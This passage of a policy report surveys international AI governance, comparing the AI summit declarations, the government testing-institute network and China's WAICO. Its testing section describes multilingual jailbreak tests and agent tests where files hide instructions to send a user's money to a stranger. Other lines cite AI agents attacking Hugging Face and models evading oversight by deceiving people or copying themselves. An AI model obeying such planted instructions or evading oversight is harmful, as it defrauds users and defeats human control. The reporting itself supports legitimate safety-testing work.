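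South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit and kept the same two levels. Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), which made safety, innovation and inclusivity equal aims. In the attached *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), they promised to coordinate their research on AI safety, which led to a network of government testing institutes.

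Ministers from 27 countries and the EU met the next day. Their text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is the most specific on safety in the series. It describes two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit in France. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda supported the statement. China, Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, are not on the Seoul list.

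Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. According to the UK government, they came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, and would take advice from governments and safety institutes on when a risk becomes unmanageable. They also promised to publish their safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company sets for itself.

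France called its meeting the "AI Action Summit" and organised it with India. Participants came from more than 100 countries. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) begins its list of priorities with making AI accessible to reduce digital divides, and goes on to market concentration, jobs and the environment. Nine countries, among them India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest with data, computing power and money. On safety, the signatories commended the two earlier summits, noted the companies' commitments and promised further work on disinformation and transparency. The thresholds that ministers had wanted to propose by then are not in the text. (It is a different text from the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which came out of a separate event.)

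The number of signatories depends on the date, because countries could still sign after the meeting. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries on the closing day. Two days later, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. China, India, Brazil and South Africa all signed.

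The United States refused to sign the third summit declaration, as did the United Kingdom, which had started the series. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said that Britain would sign only what was in its national interest, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The US government gave no immediate reason, but Vice-President JD Vance had told the summit he was there to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

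### India as host

India was the first developing country to host a summit in the series. It planned to use the role to promote "AI for All", a programme of accessible and affordable AI, and the outcome closely matched that plan, according to NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026). India organised the "AI Impact Summit" around seven themes, or *chakras* (Sanskrit for "wheels"). Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley Park, became part of one theme. The New Delhi Declaration does not name the states or officials who chaired the work on each theme, or those who drafted the text.

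Each theme produced at least one voluntary initiative, according to the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026):

- For democratising AI resources, there is a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a framework for wider access to basic AI resources and for innovation that suits local needs.
- For economic growth and social good, the Global AI Impact Commons is a platform through which countries can copy and expand uses of AI that have worked elsewhere.
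- For secure and trusted AI, the Trusted AI Commons collects technical tools, benchmarks and good practice, with a guidance note.
- For science, an International Network of AI for Science Institutions is meant to pool research capacity across regions.
- For social empowerment, a platform still in development would let countries exchange experience.
- For human capital, there are guiding principles on retraining workers and a playbook on developing an AI workforce.
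- For resilience, innovation and efficiency, there are guiding principles on energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure.

The declaration commits its endorsers to very little. They "take note of" most of the initiatives and "recognize" the others, phrases diplomats use to acknowledge a document without promising to act on it. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in about three pages, and the text includes no sum of money, deadline or supervising body. The closest it comes to an obligation is the closing sentence, in which the signatories "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". A government that wants cheaper computing power can cite the Charter in its next negotiation, but nobody has committed to supplying it.

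Some of the initiatives may still become useful. The science network looks like the one that Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI) described in *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The aims of that network include pooling resources, sharing research results openly and linking research partners and funders. Whether laboratories in poor countries benefit depends on what the richer members contribute.

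India settled the wording of its summit declaration before the leaders arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that officials in Brussels sent to member states on 10 February, nine days before the leaders met. Apart from a few spelling and grammar corrections, it is identical to the final text. The draft is marked "revised", so at least some governments had probably commented on an earlier version. France had worked in a similar way. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is dated three days before the Paris summit and describes the text as "to be adopted" there. Governments that want to influence a declaration therefore have to do so in the weeks before the summit, when the host is collecting comments. This favours those with enough officials to study drafts at short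 notice.

In New Delhi, it was still unclear who would endorse the text. The organisers were expected to publish it on Friday but did so late on Saturday, with both the United States and China among the endorsers, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, as Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reported. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The official list now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

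The list of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration is unusual in including both Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Cuba and the United States. All 27 EU members endorsed it, as did most of India's neighbours, though not Pakistan. Nearly 120 countries took part in the summit, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, so about a quarter did not endorse the text. South Africa and Nigeria are the most notable countries missing from the list, since both had signed in Paris and Nigeria had also endorsed the Bletchley Park and Seoul texts. Türkiye, which had supported the first two declarations, is also missing.

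A comparison with the Paris statement suggests why Washington accepted this text after refusing the earlier one. The Paris signatories backed the UN's planned Dialogue and Scientific Panel, warned against market concentration, and called for the protection of human rights. The New Delhi declaration does none of this and does not mention the UN. It includes respect for "national sovereignty" and the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", both of which fit the American objection to global governance. India may have had its own reasons for these choices, and the United States has not said which passages led it to accept the text.

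India also used the week for its own foreign policy. Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI* (2026) reported that on 20 February India joined Pax Silica, a group the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. Within two days, India had joined this group and published a declaration that China and Russia supported. Few governments could have done both, and it is a good example of what Patrick calls multi-alignment.

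The summit had also raised hopes among other middle powers, many of which wanted a credible way to shape AI and keep its benefits from going mainly to American and Chinese companies. Fortune called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", and said some who had hoped for a real shift in governance left with mixed feelings. Its headline put the investment at $200 billion. Most of India's gains were therefore specific to India, while the other developing countries got voluntary platforms.

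### The four texts compared

The table compares the main text of each summit on six points. For Seoul it uses the ministers' statement, because far more countries supported it than the leaders' declaration.

| Point | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | Possible "catastrophic" harm from frontier models | Weapons and loss of human oversight; plan for thresholds | Absent, apart from praise for the earlier summits | Absent; one mention of "potential security aspects" |
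| Testing | Developers are responsible for safety tests; governments build tools | Outside evaluation of risky models; shared guidelines | No plan for testing frontier models | Voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks |
| Access to compute | Absent | Easier access to "AI-related resources" for small firms and researchers | Part of a public-interest platform | Affordable "AI resources" for all countries; voluntary charter |
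| Skills | Capacity-building for developing countries | Education, retraining and joint talent development | Capacity-building; observatories on jobs | A section of its own, with principles and a playbook |
| Languages | Absent | Tests should allow for linguistic diversity | One item in a list of issues | Absent |
| Open models | Absent | Absent | A stated focus of the summit's solutions | Open-source applications, "where appropriate" |

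The first two texts centred on severe risk, and the next two left it out. The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". It also omits human rights, which all three earlier texts included. Access to computing power was absent in 2023 and became the first of the seven themes in 2026, although the New Delhi text does not use the word "compute" and contains no promise of chips or data centres.

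The New Delhi text surprisingly omits languages, even though India has 22 officially recognised languages and models often perform worse outside English. The Seoul ministers, who emphasised safety, had been more specific about languages than the Indian hosts were. Open models first appeared in the Paris text, where the French government wanted to encourage them. The New Delhi wording is slightly weaker, referring to open-source applications and other accessible approaches.

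Discussion of severe risk moved largely into the International AI Safety Report, a scientific evidence review that grew out of the Bletchley summit. Yoshua Bengio, now a co-chair of the UN panel, leads it. States at Seoul resolved to support further editions after an interim one, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the report as the largest global collaboration on AI safety to date.

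The report explains more fully than the Bletchley Declaration what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. But it contains scientific findings, and governments can be held only to statements of what they intend to do, such as those in a declaration. When the Seoul ministers wrote that they would identify thresholds for severe risk, for example, other governments could hold them to it at the next meeting.

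### Whether the summits lost their purpose

Critics argue that the summits have abandoned the problem they were created to address. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to give more attention to AI's security risks. The summit texts largely support the criticism. Governments announced in Seoul that they would work on thresholds, dropped the matter nine months later, and by 2026 had stopped mentioning severe risk. Five months after the New Delhi summit, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident much closer to the Seoul ministers' concern about evading oversight than to anything in the Indian declaration.

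The main reply is that the early summits were too small to represent the world, and that a wider membership required a wider agenda. Three African countries supported the Bletchley text and three the Seoul statement, compared with seven in Paris and 12 in New Delhi. Bhutan, Fiji, the Gambia and Suriname are among the small states that appear only on the New Delhi list. Most of these countries will never build a frontier model, and their governments have more immediate reasons to care about access, skills and jobs. A summit that ignored these concerns would struggle to attract them, let alone win their support for limits on AI later.

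The reply makes a stronger case for wide membership than for the claim that it required dropping severe risk from the agenda. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda accepted the language on catastrophic harm in 2023 and the more detailed language on weapons and loss of control in 2024. The United States and Britain, which had led the work on safety, were the governments that refused to sign in Paris. This suggests that developing countries didn't insist on dropping severe risk, and that the choices of the French and Indian hosts and the change of government in Washington mattered more.

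However, this evidence is limited because those five countries were a small, selected group, and nobody asked the 60 or so others that came later whether they would have endorsed the Seoul text. China supported the general warning at Bletchley Park but did not join the more specific Seoul statement, so precise safety commitments may reduce the number of signatories. India could have tested this by adding a short passage on severe risk to its draft, perhaps repeating what its ministers had already accepted.

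Defenders of the series also say the work on safety continued elsewhere. Examples include the scientific report and a second International Scientific Exchange on AI safety, which Singapore planned for 2026, according to MDDI. Testing institutes from several governments, whose network is the most substantial result of the early summits, also met during the New Delhi summit.

### The evaluation network

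The leaders' promise at Seoul led in November 2024 to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test advanced AI. Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Almost the same group discussed testing on the second day at Bletchley Park, but Germany and Italy no longer have seats of their own, and Kenya has joined as the only developing country. India, which hosted the 2026 summit and has one of the world's largest populations of AI users, is not a member.

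According to the network's mission statement, ISED Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the founding members wanted the benefits of AI to reach "countries at all stages of development". They planned to work together on research and common testing methods. The network cannot require companies to hand over models, and its guidance is not binding. Its value is in making different institutes' results comparable.

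Kenya's part is clearest in the joint tests. The second test examined whether the safeguards of AI models work in different languages. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore's institute led the work on two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi, Malay and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property, and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Another language model graded the answers, and people who knew the languages checked the grades.

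Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. In every language, the share of acceptable answers stayed within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English result, and protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. More worryingly, in Kiswahili, Telugu, Malay and some other languages, the models sometimes began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. They also produced more invented or meaningless text in Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. The automatic grader was a useful start but missed subtler harms. Evaluators therefore still need people who speak the language, which is a strong practical argument for including more countries.

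The results come from one run per language and a few human reviewers. Both models date from 2024 and were well below the frontier when the results appeared, so the figures may not hold for current systems. Vij and colleagues treat the findings as indicative and put more weight on the method. One of their lessons is that testers should rewrite prompts for each culture, because literal translation leaves in English names and foreign references that can distort the test.

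The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). The members presented the results in Vancouver in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

In the part on fraud and leaks, two agents worked with simulated tools so a failure could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and an agent passed if it refused. Others were harmless requests with a trap, such as a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. An agent passed if it ignored the instruction and still did the job. The testers used nine languages, including Kiswahili, Hindi and Telugu.

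Most of the tasks came from existing public collections, but Kenya wrote ten new ones on phishing and impersonation, out of 79 fraud tasks. Though the share was modest, Kenyan officials decided what some of the tests would measure, which no developing country did through the New Delhi declaration. Again, no Indian institute took part, even though the network tested agents in two of India's major languages.

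In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the new name reflects changing priorities and the need for measurement science to keep up with the technology. Britain became the coordinator. According to MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, the renaming was part of a wider trend. Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute earlier that year, and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

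The new name could mean that safety has lost favour, or it could be a way to keep a useful group together while the US government dislikes the word "safety". The network's activity since then partly supports the second reading. CAISI hosted the San Diego discussions and continues to take part, although NIST (2026), its parent agency, says it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests". Without the United States, the network would have much less access to the companies that build frontier models.

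The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed their first guidance on good practice. It explains to independent evaluators how to choose a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The French institute also advised evaluators with little money to establish first which decision a test will inform, and to begin with light tests that show whether a deeper study is worthwhile. An institute in a poorer country could use this advice without belonging to the network. The members plan to focus next on the abilities of AI agents.

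Safety work did therefore continue elsewhere, but in a much smaller group. The division between a large group that agrees on principles and a small one that examines models already existed on the second day at Bletchley Park. Later summits enlarged the first group but left the second almost unchanged.

### Geneva, June 2027

Swiss president Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland would host the next summit in Geneva, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, about a month after the second UN Dialogue in New York. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, to organise the meeting (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit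 2027*, 2026).

The 2027 Geneva summit's two priorities are using AI for innovation, prosperity and social progress, and developing it reliably and responsibly. La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) puts the expected cost at almost six million francs and reports that sponsors are to have no influence on the event. Albert Rösti, the minister who spoke for Switzerland at the UN Dialogue in July, said one of the questions Switzerland wants to stress is the participation of all countries, including developing ones, in AI. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), he also wanted closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses, and governance that works in practice.

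Severe risk could return to this agenda under the heading of responsible development, but this is not guaranteed. Some Swiss politicians want more than another general statement. *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026), a column by a member of the Swiss parliament, calls the present a critical moment in human history and argues that the summit must not end with just a nice group photo. If Switzerland follows the French and Indian practice, governments that want thresholds or testing in the Geneva text will need to persuade the Swiss drafters in the spring of 2027, well before the leaders arrive.

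## The World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai

Unlike the AI summits, WAICO is based on a treaty and is meant to have a permanent seat and fixed members. China proposed it, hosts it and has made the main offers that go with it. Most of the other founders are developing countries. By late November 2026, only two of its 38 founders, China and Russia, were known to have consented to be bound by the founding agreement, and the organisation was not yet operating.

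### From initiative to treaty

President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and China (2025) later submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology. The Global AI Governance Initiative gives equal weight to development and security, opposes exclusive groups and calls for a larger voice for developing countries. It also supports talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. WAICO departs from this last point because it is an independent organisation outside the UN system.

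Each later step took place at or around the World AI Conference, a yearly trade fair and diplomatic meeting in Shanghai. The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) again paired development with safety and described global cooperation as the only way to get the full benefit of AI, but it created no new body. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the next conference, on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported.

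The conference issued a 13-point plan the same day, which Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reproduces in full. The plan describes AI as a potential "international public good" and covers computing infrastructure, data, energy use, technical standards and safety. It proposes helping the Global South with infrastructure, joint laboratories and training. It also proposes safety measures, including risk assessments and sharing information about threats.

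Xi took the proposal to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the United States skipped the leaders' meeting, which helped Xi present China as the champion of multilateral cooperation on AI. By June 2026, China was stepping up its preparations and inviting all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

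*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) notes that no country had formally announced it would join before the signing on 16 July. Governments must have discussed the text privately beforehand, so it is unclear how much of the agreement China wrote and whether the other 28 signatories changed anything important.

### What officials have disclosed about the agreement

The full text of the agreement does not appear to be public. According to Xinhua, it sets out the organisation's purposes, principles, functions, structure, decision-making procedure and membership. Official summaries describe the purposes and functions but leave out most of the rules that would show who controls the organisation.

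| Subject | In the official summaries |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Cooperation on AI and its global governance, so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" |
| Organs | The agreement creates a structure; no details |
| Voting | The agreement sets a procedure; no details |
| Funding | No information |
| Membership | More states are welcome; conditions not described |
| Entry into force | Number of ratifications needed not given |
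| Relation to the UN | Independent; follows the purposes of the UN Charter and will explore cooperation with the UN |

The wording of the purpose comes from *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by the RCC, a grouping of post-Soviet communications authorities, adds harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI as functions.

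The most important missing rules are those on voting and money. In the UN General Assembly, every state has one vote. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched a decade ago, votes depend mostly on each member's share of the capital. China has about a quarter of the votes, enough to block any decision that needs a three-quarters majority. Chinese officials say that WAICO's members will act on the principle of "sovereign equality", which sounds closer to the Assembly's model. But equal votes would give other members less influence if China paid for most of the budget and supplied most of the staff.

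Xinhua lists three priorities for the organisation. The first is to build capacity through policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. The second is to match members that have technology to offer with members that need it, and to promote "AI+", the name of China's domestic campaign to spread AI through the economy. The third is to support the UN, including by carrying out the Global Digital Compact. None of the three deals with testing or incident reporting, although the 2025 plan proposed work on safety.

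The organisation is also unlikely to restrain its members. Membership will not affect a country's dealings with third parties or place "unnecessary" limits on its AI development, according to the same report. This makes it easier for governments to join, especially those that also buy American technology. As far as the published terms show, China, the only founder with companies near the frontier, has not accepted any outside check on those companies' models.

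The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. Later that month, Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, signed an order accepting it, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to Vesti, a Russian state news channel. Under the order, Russia's foreign ministry must notify the Chinese government, which suggests that China is the treaty's depositary, the state that holds the original and records who has joined. Until enough other states ratify or accept the agreement, the title of "founding member" reflects a political decision to take part and carries few legal duties.

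### The 38 founders

China's public statements give the number of founders but not all their names. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), based on Reuters reporting, has the fullest breakdown of the first group. It names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian countries. That makes 28, so the 29th is presumably China.

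The evidence for membership varies by country. The Chinese foreign ministry names the representatives of Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia who signed. Brasil de Fato's *Com Brasil e China, 29 países oficializam Organização Mundial de Cooperação* (2026) confirms Brazil's membership, and the RCC lists six of its own members that joined, including Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) is the source for Ethiopia and Cameroon.

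Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That brings the total to 37, and it is not clear which country is the 38th.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July | Founders not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam | 5 |
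| Africa | Cameroon, Ethiopia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo | 8 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia | None |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela | Dominica | None |
| Region unknown | – | – | 1 |

At least 29 of the 38 founders are in Asia or Africa. Russia and Brunei are high-income countries, Ethiopia, Sudan and Togo are among the world's poorest, and most of the other named founders are in between. Several founders, such as Iran, Cuba and Russia, are under heavy American sanctions, and Chinese technology is often the only advanced option available to them. But others, including Brazil, Indonesia and Vietnam, trade heavily with the United States.

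The Reuters breakdown accounts for every founder outside Asia and Africa, so the first 29 did not include any EU member, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Mexico or Argentina. India and South Africa are harder to rule out. Neither is among the 24 named founders, but 13 of the 14 unnamed ones are Asian or African. India was still very likely absent, since China would have had strong reason to publicise the signature of the world's most populous country and host of that year's AI summit. The evidence that South Africa was absent is weaker.

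Neither government appears to have given a public reason for staying out. India competes with China for leadership of the Global South and joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, in February. Pax Silica membership cannot be the whole explanation, because Kazakhstan joined the group in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later.

Representatives of 102 countries and international organisations came to the Shanghai conference, according to the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Even excluding the organisations, a large share of those countries did not sign. Some may have needed more time, as the eight signatures two weeks later suggest.

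### What China offered

Xi opened the conference on 17 July with three pledges to developing countries, which China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports:

- 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years;
- centres for cooperation on uses of AI, set up with regional and multilateral groups such as the African Union, the Arab League, BRICS and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations;
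- the use of "Mazu", a Chinese weather-warning system that relies on AI, in 30 countries.

These are promises by China, not obligations under the WAICO agreement, and nothing in the reports indicates that they are limited to members. They are also modest in size. The training pledge comes to 1,000 places a year, or seven or eight for each of the 134 members of the G77. Seven trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry but would hardly be noticeable in a country the size of Indonesia or Ethiopia. The value also depends on the courses, since a place could mean a week of lectures or a year in a laboratory.

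Mazu is the most concrete of the three offers. Many poor countries have few weather stations and little computing power, and early warning of storms and floods saves lives. Participating countries would still need local data, people who can interpret the forecasts and a way to warn those in danger.

China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, also released an action plan at the conference. The plan covers eight areas, including computing, open ecosystems and security governance, according to Tanner and colleagues. Alongside the plan, the agency released a collection of successful AI projects from more than 20 countries. Like the Global AI Impact Commons from New Delhi, the collection is useful mainly to governments that already have the staff and equipment to copy a project.

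Most of the visible progress since July has been legal and diplomatic. At the start of November, a planning official was still describing efforts to get the organisation running, according to IT之家's *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程，已有 38 国作为创始成员国加入* (2026). A week later the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, according to Cao and Sun. He reported no completed courses, new centres or secretariat appointments. Four months is a short time to set up an international organisation, and some training may have taken place without publicity, but there is no public evidence so far that a developing country has received anything through WAICO.

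### The case for joining

China mainly argues that existing forums have neglected developing countries. *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote in November that these countries are badly under-represented, and that governance is fragmented and falling behind the technology. The UN Advisory Body counted 118 countries outside seven major initiatives, which is good support for the first claim. The newspaper's argument about fragmentation is weaker, because a new organisation with 38 members adds another forum to the many that already exist.

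Developing countries have also asked for this kind of help. Governments put capacity-building first in the consultations before the UN Dialogue, and the General Assembly had called for it in resolution 78/311. WAICO provides a permanent office for this work, which neither the summits nor the Dialogue can offer. A ministry could, in principle, bring requests to the same office each year.

Kazakhstan has been the most enthusiastic founder in public. Xinhua reported that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. Russia's case for the organisation is closer to China's. *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026), from the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, presents it as a way to prevent digital inequality from growing during the AI race. *Development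 under control*, from the Belarusian state outlet SB News, puts more emphasis on controlling AI for human safety, which is much less prominent in WAICO's announced programme.

António Guterres gave the organisation some of the UN's prestige by attending the signing and calling WAICO a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. According to 财新网's *世界人工智能合作组织在上海成立 29个创始成员国签署协定* (2026), he also praised open-source AI as an important way to spread the technology's benefits and said China's experience with open models was valuable to the world. His support helped China answer the charge that it was bypassing the UN, but it does not commit UN members, who have not voted on the organisation.

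Open models may be the strongest practical argument for cooperating with China. Anyone can download them, adapt them to a local language and run them without paying for each use. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a Brookings discussion on 23 July suggested that China had done more for other countries' capacity by releasing such models than by making diplomatic commitments. This is more a reason to use Chinese technology than to join WAICO, since countries can use the models without being members. Some participants also thought commercial pressure was making Chinese companies less open, which could make a formal promise of access more valuable.

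### Dependence, duplication and control

The first objection is that members could become dependent on Chinese technology. In a July 2025 report on paying for capacity-building, the UN Secretary-General warned that countries without AI capacity risk becoming mere consumers of technology designed elsewhere, or suppliers of resources for it. WAICO could reduce that risk by training engineers and supporting joint research, but it could also increase it, because China would be by far the largest seller in an organisation that matches buyers with sellers. If members also adopt technical standards that suit Chinese products, switching to another supplier later would be more expensive.

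How much a member depends on China varies with the product. A government that has downloaded an open model can keep using it even if relations with China deteriorate, but a data centre or a weather-warning system needs spare parts, updates and foreign technicians for years. According to Xinhua, the founders respond that members remain free to work with anyone else. A country with money and engineers can make more use of that freedom than one that can't afford an alternative to the system it is given.

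Buying from American companies does not guarantee independence either. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance about their access to American frontier models after Washington held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. For a country that cannot build its own models, having two foreign suppliers is safer than having one, which is a good reason to join both WAICO and American-led groups.

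A second objection is that WAICO duplicates the UN's work. The UN Dialogue already covers capacity-building, and Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI. China replies that the organisation will support this work and help carry out the Global Digital Compact. The objection is fairly weak on capacity-building, because the UN's financing proposals rely on voluntary contributions and the need far exceeds the money available, so another donor would help.

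The concern about fragmentation is stronger for rules and standards. If WAICO harmonises standards for 38 countries while the UN, the OECD and existing technical bodies work on others, developing countries will have to send officials to more meetings and may face conflicting requirements. China's 2023 initiative avoided this problem by proposing talks on an institution within the UN framework, where every state could have helped design it. Some participants at Brookings saw a related danger that WAICO and Pax Silica together could lead governments to treat AI governance as a choice between two camps.

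The participants were sceptical of WAICO as a whole, describing it as closer to optics than a source of clear commitments, with few high-level signatories, no Western ones and few African ones. They are right about the lack of commitments and Western members, but wrong about Africa. Ten of the first 29 signatories were African, and at least three more African countries joined by the end of July.

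The rank of the signing officials varied. Deputy prime ministers signed for Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, while several later signatories sent only their ambassadors in Beijing. Chinese and Russian accounts differ on who signed for Russia. The Chinese foreign ministry names Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Vladimir Putin, but Российская газета names the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev.

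The objection that China controls the agenda is the hardest to assess while the voting rules are unknown. China chose the seat, led the preparations and has announced most of the organisation's news. A host government would normally do much of this before a secretariat exists, so it does not prove that the other members will have little influence later. Chinese officials point to the principles of equality and joint consultation. The RCC similarly hopes for balanced rules that also serve countries still building their digital capacity.

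These principles will be weaker evidence than decisions such as who becomes the first head of the secretariat, how much of the budget comes from Beijing, and whether members can put a subject on the agenda against China's wishes. Brazil and Indonesia are the founders best placed to press for real influence, because both are large markets with other potential partners. Neither is yet known to have ratified the agreement, so both could still ask for assurances first.

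## The G7, the OECD, the G20 and BRICS

Brazil, one of WAICO's founders, also adheres to the OECD's AI principles, belongs to the G20 and BRICS, and was a guest at the G7 summit of June 2026. Its influence varies among these groups. In the G20 and BRICS, Brazilian diplomats negotiate the texts. At the OECD they sit in some committees, but the members make the formal decisions, and at the G7 they can only try to persuade the hosts. AI summits have no fixed membership, but these older groups mostly settle in advance which governments will take part in drafting a rule.

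### The OECD's principles

The OECD's member governments adopted the AI Principles in May 2019, after preparatory work by about 50 experts from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. Under the five principles for AI itself, it should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent enough for people to understand and challenge its results, work securely and safely, and have someone accountable for it. The OECD also made five recommendations to governments, which are to invest in research, provide digital infrastructure, adapt their laws, prepare workers and cooperate internationally. A 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that threatens undue harm.

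The Principles have spread well beyond the OECD. In June 2019 the G20 adopted both sets of five almost word for word, so China, India, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa accepted wording that the OECD, to which they do not belong, had settled a few weeks earlier. The EU later based the definition of an AI system in its AI Act closely on the OECD's, so governments that helped write the OECD definition have influenced which products fall under European law.

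A country can adhere to the Principles without joining the OECD. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania did so on the first day, and Colombia and Costa Rica have since become OECD members. Egypt and Singapore adhered later. Adhering is an easy way to show support, but countries that do so late accept a finished text. Full membership takes years of legal and economic reviews. The OECD opened accession talks with Brazil in 2022 and with Indonesia in 2024, so two BRICS members have also been trying to join an organisation made up mostly of rich countries.

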